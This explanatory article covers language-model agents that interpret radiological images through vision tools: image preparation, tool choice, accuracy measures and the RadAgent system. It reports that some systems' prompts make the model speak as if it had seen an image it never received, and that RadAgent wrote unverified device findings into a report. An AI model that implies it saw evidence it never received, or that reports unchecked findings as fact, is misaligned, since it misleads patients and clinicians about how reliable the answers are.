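# Language models that read radiological images through tools, and how reliable their descriptions are

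## How a radiological image becomes text for a language model

Radiology uses images of the inside of the body to find and treat disease. A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to read and write text. Hospitals, researchers and patients now use language models with radiological images, often through a separate program called a vision tool. The tool examines the X-ray or scan and returns a few sentences or numbers, which the language model uses to write its answer. The person asking never sees this step. An error in the tool's output will carry over into the answer unless another part of the system catches it.

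### Images and reports

A radiograph is an X-ray picture. X-rays pass through the body onto a detector, and because bone stops more of them than air does, they form a flat image in shades of grey. Everything along a ray's path lands on the same spot, so a chest radiograph cannot show how deep anything lies, as the National Cancer Institute explains. Computed tomography (CT) recovers the depth. *Computed Tomography* (2022), from the US biomedical imaging institute NIBIB, describes how the scanner rotates a narrow X-ray beam around the patient and a computer turns the signals into cross-sectional slices, then stacks them into a three-dimensional image, called a volume. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) produces similar volumes with a strong magnet and radio waves, usually several per examination, each bringing out different tissues.

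A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in these images, then writes a report. *How to Read Your Chest X-ray Report*, a patient guide on RadiologyInfo.org, lists the report's parts: the type of exam, the patient's history and the reason for the exam, any earlier images used for comparison, the technique, the findings and the impression. The findings are the radiologist's observations from the image, given region by region, such as "No pneumothorax or pleural effusion" (no air and no fluid around the lungs). The impression is a short summary at the end that gives the most important findings, their possible causes and what to do next, for instance a CT to look more closely at a new nodule.

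Two features of these reports matter when software imitates them. First, if a report does not mention a region, the guide explains, the radiologist usually looked there and found nothing wrong. A sentence or two from a vision tool reads the same but gives no such assurance. Second, the impression draws on more than the image. In the sample abdominal CT report in *All About Your Radiology Report*, from the same site, the impression begins by stating that nothing on the scan explains the patient's abdominal pain, which nobody could write without knowing why the patient came.

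### The agent loop

Bluethgen, Van Veen and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Systems in Radiology*, define an agent as a language model that runs in a loop with access to external tools and has some freedom to decide which to use, when and how. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Modern LLMs Act as Agent Cores in Radiology Environments?*, divide such a system into a core language model, a set of tools and a memory that holds intermediate results. *CXRAgent* (2025), a design for chest X-rays, is an example of this loop. The model checks whether it has enough information to answer. If it doesn't, it picks one or more tools, adds their output to a running log and checks again. It answers once the log contains enough information.

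Here is an invented example. A woman uploads two files to a medical assistant: a chest radiograph taken this morning, and a phone photo of a printed report from March. She asks whether the fluid near her lung has gone. The assistant's software stores both files and gives the language model her question and the two file names. The language model replies with a tool call, a structured request to another program:

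```
describe_xray(image_path="chest_today.png",
              question="Is there fluid around the lungs?")
```

The surrounding software, not the language model itself, runs this request. It opens the file, passes the pixels to a vision model and puts the result into the agent's context, which is the text the language model has available when it writes. The result is "There is a small left pleural effusion. The heart size is normal." None of the radiograph's pixels are available after this point. The agent then calls optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns a picture of text into text, and gets back the line "Small left pleural effusion" from the March report. It tells the woman that the fluid is still there and has not changed much.

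The radiograph is still on the disk, and the agent can send another question about it, but it will again receive only words. The claim that the fluid "has not changed much" is based only on the word "small" appearing twice. An effusion can double in size and still be small, and the March image was never in the system, so the two images could not be compared.

Real interfaces look much like the invented one. *EATS* (2026) documents the default tools of MedRAX, a chest X-ray agent. One of them, a report generator, takes the path of an image file and returns a full radiology report with findings and an impression, the same format as a report signed by a doctor. General agent software has similar tools. The one described in CrewAI's *Vision Tool* documentation takes an image's path or web address, an optional question and a complexity level, which determines which model examines the image. The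 agent writes its response from the text the tool returns.

### Direct reading and describe-then-reason

In direct reading, the model that gives the answer receives the image itself, so it must be a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images as well as text. In a describe-then-reason pipeline, one model or program writes a description of the image, and another model reasons from that description alone.

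CXReasonAgent (Lee, Yoon and Choi, 2026), a system for chest X-rays, is a pure case of the pipeline because its language model never has access to the radiograph. The language model works out which of 12 diagnostic tasks a question belongs to, and whether the user wants a measurement or a marked-up picture, then calls the matching tool. The tool measures the image by fixed geometric rules and returns the measurement, the clinical criterion and the conclusion. In one of the paper's examples, the agent is asked about the size of the heart and reports a cardiothoracic ratio (the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest) of 0.42, which is normal because it is below the usual limit of 0.5. Two VLMs that read the same image directly gave about 0.6 and 0.40, and the first wrongly concluded that the heart was enlarged. This is a single example that Lee, Yoon and Choi selected, but it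 shows why a measuring tool is useful. The system's prompt also instructs the language model to speak as if it had reviewed the image, so users cannot tell from the wording of an answer that it had not.

*X-Ragent* (2026) takes the opposite approach. Its model first assesses the whole radiograph itself, then decides whether to call tools that pick out a region, crop it or look up evidence about a condition. A separate program adds measurements if the image passes a validity check. The image stays in the model's context throughout. MedRAX's prompt similarly tells the model to rely on its own visual reasoning and treat the tools as complementary evidence. An agent can therefore call several tools and still read the image directly.

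The simplest reason to give a language model a description instead of the image is that some models accept only text. ChatWise's *Auxiliary Visual Model* page describes a chat application that checks whether the chosen model can take an uploaded image and, if not, has a second model write a description for the first. In the same chat window, the chosen model may receive either the image or only a description, depending on a menu setting.

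A better reason to use tools is that they can take over jobs that remain difficult for language models. Bluethgen and colleagues include segmentation (outlining an organ or a lesion) and finding anatomical landmarks for measurement among these jobs. Plenty of specialist software is available. Radiology accounted for 76% of the 1,430 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by the end of 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Lee and colleagues add that a new tool extends an agent to a new task without the expense of retraining a large model.

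A CT of 300 slices, each 512 by 512 points, has about 79 million values, far more than a prompt can usually hold as images at full detail. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 200 publications in *Volumetric Radiology AI in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* and found that most multimodal models work on selected flat images, compressed representations or text taken from reports. They think this can be enough when the decisive evidence is in a few images or already in a report. It is not enough for questions about the extent of a lesion or change between examinations, where the evidence is spread through the whole volume.

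The last reason is that a pipeline leaves a log of each call and result, which a clinician or an engineer can review. Ye and colleagues count such audit trails among the requirements for trustworthy systems. CXReasonAgent goes further than most, since a user can ask for the measurement lines drawn on the X-ray and check them by eye. A text log records the words the language model received but does not show whether they fit the image.

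Lee and colleagues checked the evidence their own tools extracted, and manual review supported it in 1,198 of 1,200 cases. All of these cases came from 12 tasks they chose because the tools handle them reliably.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the reference standard

Researchers measure how often descriptions are right by comparing them with a reference standard, the best available determination of what the patient has. For fluid around the lung, that could be a CT from the same day or the joint judgment of several radiologists. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who test positive, and specificity is the share of patients without it who test negative.

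Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vision tool describes 200 chest radiographs, and that the reference standard puts an effusion in 50 of them.

| | Effusion (reference standard) | No effusion (reference standard) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description mentions an effusion | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Description does not | 10 | 135 | 145 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Sensitivity is 40/50, or 80%, and specificity is 135/150, or 90%. The 10 missed effusions are omissions, findings in the image that the description leaves out. The 15 false mentions are hallucinated findings, which are absent from the image.

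The chance that a particular mention is correct differs from both percentages. In the table, it is 40/55, or 73%. If the same tool read 1,000 radiographs of mostly healthy people, 20 of whom had an effusion, it would mention 16 real effusions and 98 that do not exist, so only 14% of its mentions would be correct. An agent that receives one sentence about one patient cannot tell which of these settings it is in unless someone supplies that information.

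The reference standard can be wrong too. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* notes that researchers can rarely establish with absolute certainty whether a patient has a disease, and that a study can therefore only measure how well the test and the reference standard agree. If the reference in the example were one radiologist's report, and it missed five small effusions that the tool mentioned, five of the 15 "hallucinated" findings would be real. Sensitivity would then be 45/55 (82%) and specificity 135/145 (93%).

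Free text is also difficult because someone has to decide whether "possible trace effusion" counts as a mention. According to *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, the STARD guideline, a checklist for accuracy studies, asks researchers to state such cut-offs, the reference standard, and whether the readers of one test knew the result of the other. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a version for AI tests.

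### Who uses these systems

Hospitals widely use AI on images but use language models much less for reporting. In the UK, 75% of radiology departments use AI of some kind and 58% use it to help identify features on scans, but only 11% use it to draft reports, according to the 2025 census that the Royal College of Radiologists published in June 2026. Those figures do not separate agents from simpler software. Most of the agents described above are research systems, but one commercial product, HOPPR's Presto, is close to the pipeline. It drafts reports in the radiologist's own template from the findings of whichever AI models a practice has chosen, and extracts measurements from scanned PDFs, according to a product announcement in Imaging Technology News, *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026).

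Patients are probably the largest group. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, 34% used chatbots for health, and 22% did so to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 2026). In a 2026 poll by the health-policy organisation KFF, 13% of the public had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or doctors' notes, to an AI tool. An unknown share of those uploads was radiological. Patients also have a reason to ask early, because they now read 44% of radiology reports before the ordering doctor does, according to research cited in Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026).

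### Where an error can enter

Many things could have gone wrong for the woman with the two files. Software has to convert the scanner's file into an ordinary picture, and a poor choice of grey levels or shrinking the picture can erase a finding before any model runs. The agent may send the picture to an unsuitable tool. The tool may base its description on the wording of the question and general knowledge instead of the image, or produce a mirage, a confident description of an image it never received. A description that does depend on the image can still include a hallucinated finding, omit a real one or get the laterality wrong, confusing left and right. OCR may drop the word "no" from the photographed report. Detail is lost when a word like "small" replaces a picture. The language model may then accept a wrong output or, when two outputs conflict, choose the wrong one. Developers who test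 each part separately may miss failures that appear only when the parts run together. The system may also answer a question that it should have passed to a radiologist.

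## Preparing the image the tool will read

Scanners and X-ray machines save images as DICOM files, the standard format of medical imaging. General vision-language models take ordinary pictures such as PNG or JPEG files. The conversion program determines the brightness range, which slices are included and the image size.

### From scanner values to 256 greys

A DICOM file contains a grid of numbers, called pixel data, and a list of labelled fields, called the metadata or header. The fields include the patient's name, the date, the slice's position in the body and the instructions for turning the numbers into a picture.

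The numbers in a CT file encode Hounsfield units (HU), a scale of how strongly a material stops X-rays. Water is 0 and air is about −1000. According to NEMA's *DICOM PS3.3 2026c* (2026), part of the current standard, software converts a stored number to HU by multiplying it by the rescale slope and adding the rescale intercept, both of which are in the file's header. With a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1024, a common pair, a stored 174 is −850 HU and a stored 74 is −950 HU.

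A 12-bit file can hold 4,096 different values, but the pictures that vision models take usually have 256 greys. If software spread all 4,096 values over them, each grey would cover 16 HU, and two tissues 10 HU apart would often look identical. Radiologists get around this by windowing. They choose a centre, or level (L), and a width (W), and the software spreads only that range over the greys:

```
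grey = 255 × (value − (L − W/2)) / W, clipped to 0 and 255
```

Pixel values below the window become black and those above it become white. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.3 2024c* (2024) gives this formula and a default version with slightly shifted edges. Using the default changes the results below by less than a fifth of a grey level.

Healthy lung measures roughly −850 HU after a deep breath, and −950 HU is a common threshold for emphysema (destroyed lung tissue). A typical lung window, with L −600 and W 1500, runs from −1350 to 150. It maps a spot at −850 HU to a gray value of 255 × 500/1500 = 85 and a spot at −950 HU to 255 × 400/1500 = 68, a visible difference. A soft-tissue window with L 40 and W 400 runs from −160 to 240. Both spots are below that range, so both become 0.

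| Value | Lung window | Soft-tissue window | Lung window, rescaling forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| −850 HU | 85 | 0 | 255 |
| −950 HU | 68 | 0 | 242 |

The last column shows the result of a programming error. If the software skips the slope and intercept, it treats the stored values 174 and 74 as HU, and the lungs come out almost white.

The soft-tissue image shows the heart well, and a tool that receives it has no sign that anything is missing. *ESR Essentials*, guidance for radiologists from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, warns that some hazy or partly solid lung lesions may not be visible at all in such a window. The lung window shows less contrast between soft tissues. A liver lesion 20 HU darker than its surroundings is about 13 grey levels darker in the soft-tissue window but only 3 in the lung window. In the narrow liver window that the same guidance mentions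 (L 100, W 200), the difference is about 26.

### Sending more than one window

No single window suits every tissue, so developers often send several. In *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026), the software rendered every chest CT slice in the lung and soft-tissue windows above, sent both images in one request and identified the windows in the text.

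The other common method puts three windows into the red, green and blue channels of one colour picture. Google's open medical model MedGemma 1.5 uses this method for CT, with red covering −1024 to 1024 HU, green −135 to 215 HU and blue 0 to 80 HU (*MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, 2026). The two spots in the lung get red values of 22 and 9, and 0 in both other channels, so only the red channel distinguishes them.

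A developer who upgrades a tool has to check these ranges again. The previous version uses the same green and blue ranges, but the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) gives its first window as L −100 and W 2250, which would turn the spot at −950 HU into 31 instead of 9. Old conversion code would run on the new model without an error, but the lungs would be darker or lighter than in the model's training images.

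Some evidence suggests that the extra windows help. In *Representation geometry shapes task performance in vision-language modeling for CT enterography* (2026), a study of bowel CT, putting three windows in the colour channels gave the highest accuracy of the encodings tried, 56.8% compared with 33% for guessing. Adding front and side views lowered accuracy by 7.8 percentage points. The study covers one type of scan and one fairly weak classifier, so it supports trying several windows but doesn't establish which ones to use.

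An agent can also choose the window itself. *RadAgent* (2026), an agent for chest CT, has a windowing tool with presets for lung, bone, abdomen and mediastinum (the middle of the chest). *ABRA* (Maksudov, Curran and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a full radiology viewer. The agent then has to pick a window that suits the question, and anyone reviewing the log needs to know which one it picked.

MRI has no equivalent of Hounsfield units, so the software has to scale each scan by its own values. MedGemma 1.5 maps the lowest value to black and the highest to white, so one very bright point can darken everything else. For example, if the tissue reaches 1,000 and a single artefact reaches 4,000, all the tissue appears in the darkest quarter of the grey range. The *Zero-shot evaluation* recipe avoids this by cutting off the lowest and highest half percent of values. With either method, the same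 grey need not mean the same thing in two MRI scans.

Radiographs have no Hounsfield units either, but NEMA's *DICOM PS3.17 2026c* (2026) notes that digital detectors record a very wide range of values, so the images still need a display transformation. The header specifies whether low values should look black or white, and software that ignores this field can show the image as a negative.

### Choosing the series and the slices

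A CT examination usually contains several series, or stacks of slices, which may differ in thickness, sharpness or whether the contrast dye had reached the arteries. Fixed rules can usually choose the series for the tool to read. *CT-PrepAgent* (2026) compared a language-model agent with expert rules that rank series by priority, slice count, slice thickness and pixel size. The agent matched the rules in 35 of the 37 examinations that the rules could settle. It also broke ties in five more, but random tie-breaking produced usable output for the same five. The system set aside 18 examinations that had no suitable series, which is better than describing an unsuitable one.

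The header can be wrong about a series, for example when slices are lost in a transfer but a summary still lists the original number. Avelar (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Verdicts*, removed or shifted slices in 60 pairs of chest CTs and added a false header summary that reported complete coverage. Claude Haiku 5.5 had spotted nearly all of these defects from the image. It gave up 2% of its correct detections when the false summary came with the image, and 91% when the summary came after its answer. A short program that compared the two images directly, without a language model, missed 1 of 360 altered views. Ordinary code should check for missing slices, using the recorded position of every slice instead of a summary field.

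The next step is choosing slices. *XGLASS* (Glöckler and Ropinski, 2026) used chest CTs of 240 slices. A single random slice showed the finding in question about 10% of the time, and ten random slices included at least one that showed it 49% of the time. With ten slices picked by the paper's trained selector, this rose to 56% overall and 76% for the disease on which the selector did best.

Sending every slice can make the results worse. When a model read 30 selected slices one at a time, its F1 score, which combines the share of findings caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 11.3 points higher than when it read all 240. False alarms are a likely reason. Suppose a model wrongly reports a nodule on 2% of healthy slices, and the software reports a nodule if the model flags any slice. With 48 slices and independent errors, 62% of healthy patients would get a false alarm. Neighbouring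 slices look alike, so the real figure would be lower, but it would still rise with each added slice.

Sampling slices at even intervals is the usual compromise, but it leaves gaps. MedGemma 1.5 takes at most 85 slices per request, spread evenly over the stack. From 300 slices 1 mm apart, it gets one every 3.5 mm. If the software stacks two reconstructions of the same scan, the 85 slices must cover 600, and the gap grows to 7 mm, wide enough for a 5 mm nodule to fall between two slices. The *Zero-shot evaluation* recipe takes a slice every 5 mm and leaves out the top and bottom tenths of the scan, so it can miss the tips of the lungs.

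Fu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CT-Navigator*, first give the model one large picture with 64 sampled slices. The model then requests individual slices by number, including ones that were not in the overview, specifying the window in each request. It answered 79.5% of the questions in their own benchmark correctly, 17.6 percentage points more than the strongest competitor. The method depends on the model detecting something in the overview that leads it to request the right slice.

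Many published scores don't measure whether a model can choose the right images. In *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.48 with the patient's history alone and 1.14 when it also received key images. Radiologists had picked those images, so someone had already found the abnormality.

### Resizing

Most tools shrink large pictures. Suppose a chest radiograph is 3,000 pixels tall and covers 43 cm, which makes a 5 mm nodule 35 pixels wide. The nodule is 12 pixels wide if the image is shrunk to 1,024 pixels, the limit for radiographs in the *Zero-shot evaluation* recipe. It is 10 pixels wide at MedGemma's 896 pixels, and under 3 at the 224 pixels many older classifiers use. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) found that higher resolution helped most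 with small spots and findings defined by a thin edge.

Commercial services also limit image size, and *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) measured the limits for seven current models. Claude shrinks a picture to at most 2,576 pixels on the long side and about 3.75 million pixels in total, so the radiograph above, if originally 2,500 pixels wide, would arrive about 2,100 pixels tall. Gemini's default keeps roughly 2,300 to 2,600 pixels on the long side. The OpenAI models keep the full size by default but reject pictures above about 31 million pixels. The calling software must report that error, or the agent may answer without an image.

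These limits matter most for overview pictures. Sixty-four full-size CT slices make a square 4,096 pixels on each side. After Claude shrinks it, each slice is about 240 pixels wide instead of 512.

Cutting the picture into pieces recovers much of the detail. Vohra and Xu asked 601 questions about small objects in photographs, and sending an overview plus up to nine tiles raised the accuracy of Claude and Gemini by 11.1 to 14.5 percentage points. Letting the model name a region and then sending that region from the original worked about as well and used fewer image tokens. They tested pictures such as street scenes and satellite images. The gain for radiographs could be larger or smaller, because a faint nodule has much less contrast than a car. A crop can also remove the clues to where in the body it came from, so the magnifier in CT-Navigator returns the crop along with the whole slice,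 with a box around the region.

### Left, right and the side marker

Radiological images conventionally show the patient as if facing the viewer, so the patient's right side is on the left of the picture. A conversion script can save a mirror image if it ignores that coordinates increase towards the patient's left in DICOM but towards the right in NIfTI, a format popular in research.

A model can also misread a correct image. Koser, Kirscher and colleagues (2026), in *Do 3D CT Vision-language Models See the Nodule?*, inserted artificial nodules into chest CTs and asked models which side they were on. For nodules of 20 mm or more, Qwen3-VL, a general model, named the wrong side 89% of the time. Guessing would be right about half the time, and the model's answer switched for 92% of the volumes when the researchers mirrored them, so it was not guessing. The researchers chose the input format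 for this model themselves, which may have contributed to the errors.

An error this consistent is easy to find with a few test images whose side is known, and a sentence in the prompt may fix it. In *MedGround* (2026), a vision-language model used to check chest X-ray labels rejected some correct mentions of left and right. Stating the viewing convention raised the pass rate on these cases from 88.95% to 97.22%.

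Radiographers also place a metal "L" or "R" on the detector, and the letter appears near the edge of the radiograph. An agent can zoom in on the letter, as one does in an example from *MEDVISTAGYM* (2026), unless the edge has been cropped off. The letter is backwards if the image has been mirrored.

### Earlier examinations

A tool that takes one file path receives only one examination, so it could not have compared the woman's two radiographs even if she had uploaded the one from March. MedGemma 1.5 can take chest X-rays from several dates, and it scored 65.7% accuracy on a test of identifying changes between them, compared with 61.1% for its predecessor. If a tool accepts two images, the software should prepare both with the same window and size, because a difference in conversion can look like a change in the patient.

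### Photographs of films and screens

Patients and small clinics often have only a printed film or a picture on a screen, which they photograph with a phone. The photograph fixes the window. If the film shows a CT in a soft-tissue window, the lungs are black and no processing will restore their detail. The photograph also lacks the image header, which includes the date and the distance between pixels, so software cannot measure a nodule in millimetres unless the film carries a scale. Glare can hide part of a lung or look like a white patch, tilt distorts proportions, and careless framing can cut off the lower corners of the lungs, where small effusions collect.

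*Bridging the analog divide* (Codlin, Dao and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss under good conditions. The team printed chest X-rays of 1,466 adults in Viet Nam on film, photographed the films with an inexpensive phone, and ran Genki, a program that detects signs of tuberculosis, on both the photographs and the original DICOM files. The area under the curve, which is the chance that the program scores a random patient with tuberculosis above a random person without it, was 0.94 for the DICOM files and 0.92 for the photographs. The difference was not statistically significant.

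The program raised more false alarms on photographs of X-rays than on DICOM files. With thresholds set to catch 91.4% of the tuberculosis cases, its specificity was 89.3% on DICOM files and 81.1% on photographs, which means about 151 and 266 false alarms among the 1,408 people without tuberculosis. The thresholds also differed, at 0.20 for DICOM files and 0.23 for photographs, because X-rays of healthy lungs scored slightly higher when photographed. A pipeline that accepts both kinds of file should identify which kind it has received.

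Codlin and colleagues worked in a dark room with a light box and a tripod. They did not test tilt, room light or low resolution, which are normal in a photograph taken at a kitchen table. Genki is also built for this one task and for photographed films, so its results are weak evidence of how a general vision-language model would perform.

### What to record with every call

The text a tool returns is hard to check later without knowing which picture it describes. The software can store these details next to each result:

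- The file: its DICOM identifier or a checksum, and whether it is an original, an export or a photograph.
- The series: its identifier and description, the slice thickness, and the number of slices found.
- The slice: its number and its position in the body in millimetres, along with any flip or rotation.
- The window: level and width for each picture or colour channel, or the scaling method for MRI.
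- The size: pixels in the original, in the picture sent, and after the service's own shrinking, with the coordinates of any crop.

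## Choosing the tool that reads the image

The woman in the first example asked whether the fluid near her lung had gone. Her agent could send this morning's radiograph to several kinds of program, and the agent's choice determines what it can tell her. The table gives invented examples of what each kind might return for this image.

| Tool | Output | What it can answer | What it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|---|
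| Classifier | "Effusion: 0.72" | Does the picture resemble training pictures labelled "effusion"? | How much fluid there is, or anything about a disease not on its list |
| Segmentation or measurement program | An outline of the fluid, or a width or ratio | Where is it, and how large is it in the picture? | Whether the outlined area is really fluid |
| Report generator | "Small left pleural effusion. Heart size is normal." | What would a report on this picture probably contain? | How certain each sentence is |
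| VLM asked a question | "Yes, there is a small effusion on the left." | Almost any question about the picture | Whether the picture was good enough to answer it |
| Crop or zoom function | An enlarged picture of the lower left lung | Did shrinking the picture hide a detail? | Anything, unless a model that takes images reads the crop |

The agent has to turn this output into a sentence, and the sentence often claims more than the output supports.

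### Classifiers

In an example from *MedRAX* (Fallahpour, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a user asks the agent to mark the main disease on a chest X-ray. The classifier, which covers 18 findings, returns 95% for effusion and 86% for atelectasis (partly collapsed lung). The agent picks effusion because it has the higher score, and tells the user that the X-ray "shows clear signs" of it. But the classifier scores each finding separately, so the higher score doesn't make effusion the main disease. The score also doesn't measure how clear the signs are. The 95% is a probability only if someone has checked that about 95 of 100 X-rays with that score really show an effusion.

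Software uses a threshold to turn a classifier's score into "present" or "absent". *CARE-X* (Ranjit, Porya and colleagues, 2026) describes a chest X-ray VLM from Microsoft with a built-in classifier. On a test of whether an abnormality was present, a threshold of 0.5 gave a sensitivity of 94.3% and a specificity of 65.6%. At 0.6, sensitivity was 85.5% and specificity 81.3%. An image that scores 0.55 is classed as abnormal at 0.5 and normal at 0.6. An ordinary VLM writes "yes" or "no" without a score, so a hospital cannot adjust it this way.

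A threshold chosen at one hospital may not suit another. *MammoSeek* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a public breast cancer classifier on mammograms (breast X-rays) from two sources. The classifier ranked examinations equally well on both, with an area under the curve of 0.80. The threshold from the first source caught 45% of the breasts with cancer there, but only 24% of the suspicious breasts in the second. The scores had shifted between the sources, so developers need to set thresholds on local images.

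When a finding is rare, most alerts are false, as in the effusion example in the first section. Ranjit and colleagues tested CARE-X on 1,047 radiographs from Indian hospitals for five serious conditions, each present in at most 5.2% of them. For fractures, sensitivity was 62% and specificity 64%. Even if 5.2% of the radiographs showed a fracture, only about 9% of the fracture alerts would be correct. The share could be lower on new radiographs, because the team chose the thresholds on the same radiographs it used for the test. An agent that receives only "fracture: positive" will probably write that the patient has a fracture. The tool should also return the score, the threshold and the share of alerts that proved correct on similar patients.

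### Measurement programs

A measurement program is useful when a diagnosis depends on a number. In an experiment separate from the CARE-X model, Ranjit and colleagues gave measuring tools to Qwen3-VL-4B, a small general-purpose vision-language model. The tools use outlines of the heart and lungs to calculate the cardiothoracic ratio, which helps show whether the heart is enlarged.

The upper limit for a normal cardiothoracic ratio depends on the direction of the X-rays. It is 0.50 if they entered through the patient's back and 0.55 if they entered through the front, which makes the heart look larger, so a ratio of 0.52 is abnormal in the first view and normal in the second. For widening of the mediastinum, specificity was 74.8% when the VLM judged the view from the picture and 99.5% when the researchers supplied the correct view. Software should read the view from the file's header when it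 is recorded there.

The tools raised the F1 score by an average of 43.6 percentage points across five conditions, compared with the same VLM judging by eye. This overstates their value because the researchers supplied the correct view and derived the correct answers from the same measuring method that the tools use. The test therefore mainly measured whether the VLM could relay the tools' results. One of the five conditions also had only seven images.

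A second test covered 122 patients whose CT had confirmed an enlarged structure in the chest. The VLM identified 94.3% of them with tools. Without tools it identified 79.5%, or 83.6% when it also received a copy of the image with the organs outlined. Because every patient had the condition, a program that always answered "enlarged" would have scored 100%. Microsoft's *Introducing CARE-X* acknowledges this and reports that a study with healthy patients is under way.

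Most of the remaining errors occurred close to the limit. In one case the VLM treated a ratio of 0.51 as above 0.55. Ordinary code can make that comparison reliably. CXReasonAgent, the text-only agent from the first section, avoids the problem because its tools make the comparison.

Lee and colleagues tested this design on 1,946 conversations. With Gemini 3 Flash as its language model, the agent's answers matched the reference evidence 99.7% of the time. When the same model read the radiographs directly, it gave a complete answer to 98.3% of the questions but matched the evidence 43.1% of the time. The reference evidence came from the same measuring program that the agent uses, so the result shows that the agent reports measurements correctly, but not that the measurements are right. Lee and colleagues note that the agent may pass on a wrong measurement, and they have not established whether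 it could detect one.

Some measurements should never reach the language model. The validity check in *X-Ragent* withheld measurements for 31% of the questions in one benchmark because the view was unsuitable or the outlines were unusable. Without the check, in one case, a measurement from an unsuitable view put the right lung at about a third of the left lung's area, and the model then changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Overall accuracy was only slightly higher with the check (71.7%) than without it (71.4%), but the check adds little overhead.

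### Report generators and question-answering models

A report generator is the easiest tool to use because its output is already in sentences, but this also makes its errors hard to spot. "Heart size is normal" reads the same whether the model detected the heart's outline or reproduced a sentence common in its training reports.

A VLM that takes questions can cover subjects that no classifier covers, but the agent has to ask the right ones. Asking "Is there fluid on the left?" will not reveal a fracture on the right. The answers may also be poor if the VLM is weak. MedRAX uses two specialist VLMs, CheXagent and LLaVA-Med. When Fallahpour and colleagues tested versions of these models alone on questions with six options, where guessing gives 17%, they scored 39.5% and 28.7%. GPT-4o, the general model that runs the agent, scored 56.4% alone, so it received answers from models that were less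 accurate than it was on the same kind of question.

### Zooming

Calcium specks under a millimetre wide can be an early sign of breast cancer, and they disappear when software shrinks a mammogram. MammoSeek gives Qwen3-VL-8B all four views of an examination, a zoom tool and a list of suspicious regions from a detection program. The zoom tool returns a close crop, a wider crop for context and a third picture that preserves differences among the brightest values, because ordinary windowing merges a cluster of specks into one white patch that looks like a lump.

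Ding and colleagues compared three ways of using the tool. The table gives results first for the US mammograms and then for VinDr-Mammo, a public dataset from outside the US. A location counted as correct only if the system also flagged the breast for more tests.

| Method | Zooms per examination | Main finding located correctly | F1 for the described findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No zooming | 0 | 30% / 32% | 0.17 / 0.11 |
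| Forced zooming | 2.2 / 1.9 | 32% / 35% | 0.23 / 0.30 |
| Agent chooses | 1.0 / 0.8 | 35% / 43% | 0.24 / 0.38 |

The agent did better when it could choose whether to zoom than when it was forced to, clearly so on the second dataset, and it zoomed about half as often. Most regions on the detector's list are false alarms, so each unnecessary zoom may have given the agent another chance to accept one.

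Zooming hardly affected how well the system separated women with cancer from those without. The area under the curve was about 0.82 with all three methods, and removing the agent changed it by about 0.01, so the specialist image models determine that part of the accuracy. The agent adds the location and description of each finding, and its judgment also made decisions on the second dataset less cautious. The system missed about half of the positive breasts in both datasets. The reference standard for the second dataset was the radiologists' assessment, not biopsy.

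### RadAgent

*RadAgent*, published in April 2026, combines most of these tools to write reports on chest CTs. Its core is Qwen3-14B, a language model that takes only text, although according to its prompt it is "already provided with the CT image".

It has ten tools:

- Two use CT-Chat, a VLM for CT volumes. One writes a draft report and the other answers questions about the whole scan.
- One sends selected slices to Gemma 3, a general VLM, with a question.
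- One is a classifier, CT-CLIP, which returns probabilities for 18 findings.
- Two are segmentation programs. One outlines organs, and the other outlines fluid around the lungs or heart.
- Three pick slices. They return the slice where an outlined region is largest, several slices across the region, or evenly spaced slices from the whole scan.
- One applies a window.

The agent first calls CT-Chat for a draft. It then works through a checklist of nine parts: the airways, the lungs, the pleura (the lining around the lungs), the heart, the vessels and mediastinum, the diaphragm and upper abdomen, the bones, the chest wall, and any medical devices. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted this list and a radiologist corrected it.

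At each step, the agent writes out its current list of findings, called a scratchpad, and the next tool call. If two tools give conflicting results, the agent is instructed to call more tools and follow the majority. After finishing the checklist, the agent turns the final scratchpad into a report, which does not have to mention the tools.

Two published logs show how errors can enter a report. In the first, the agent asked CT-Chat about each part of the checklist, and the final report states that "devices like catheters, tubes, lines, pacemakers, or surgical clips were present". This repeats the checklist's wording with "were present" added, so a doctor can't tell which device the patient has.

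In the second log, CT-Chat mistakenly responded to the question about devices by requesting the CT volume. The agent then extracted five slices, spaced about 50 apart, and sent them to Gemma 3. Gemma 3 described several catheters, a surgical clip and a possible pacemaker wire, and the agent included them all in its report. Readers cannot tell whether these devices exist, because the agent did not check them with another tool and the log does not include the radiologist's report. The paper still presents this as successful recovery from an error. The agent also skipped the windowing tool, so the slices showed little contrast between soft tissues.

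#### Training and accuracy

The researchers trained the agent with reinforcement learning, which makes the behaviour that scores better over many attempts more likely. The agent made eight attempts at each training scan. The score depended mainly on agreement with the radiologist's report, first on the 18 findings and then on all abnormal findings. Smaller parts of the score rewarded tool calls that ran without errors, the use of varied tools, and calls whose results were useful later.

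After 90 of the 150 training steps, the researchers reduced the reward for variety and added a score from another language model that rewarded the agent for following the checklist in a sensible order. The agent stopped following the checklist without this score, but using the score from the start made the reports worse, probably because the agent explored fewer ways of using its tools.

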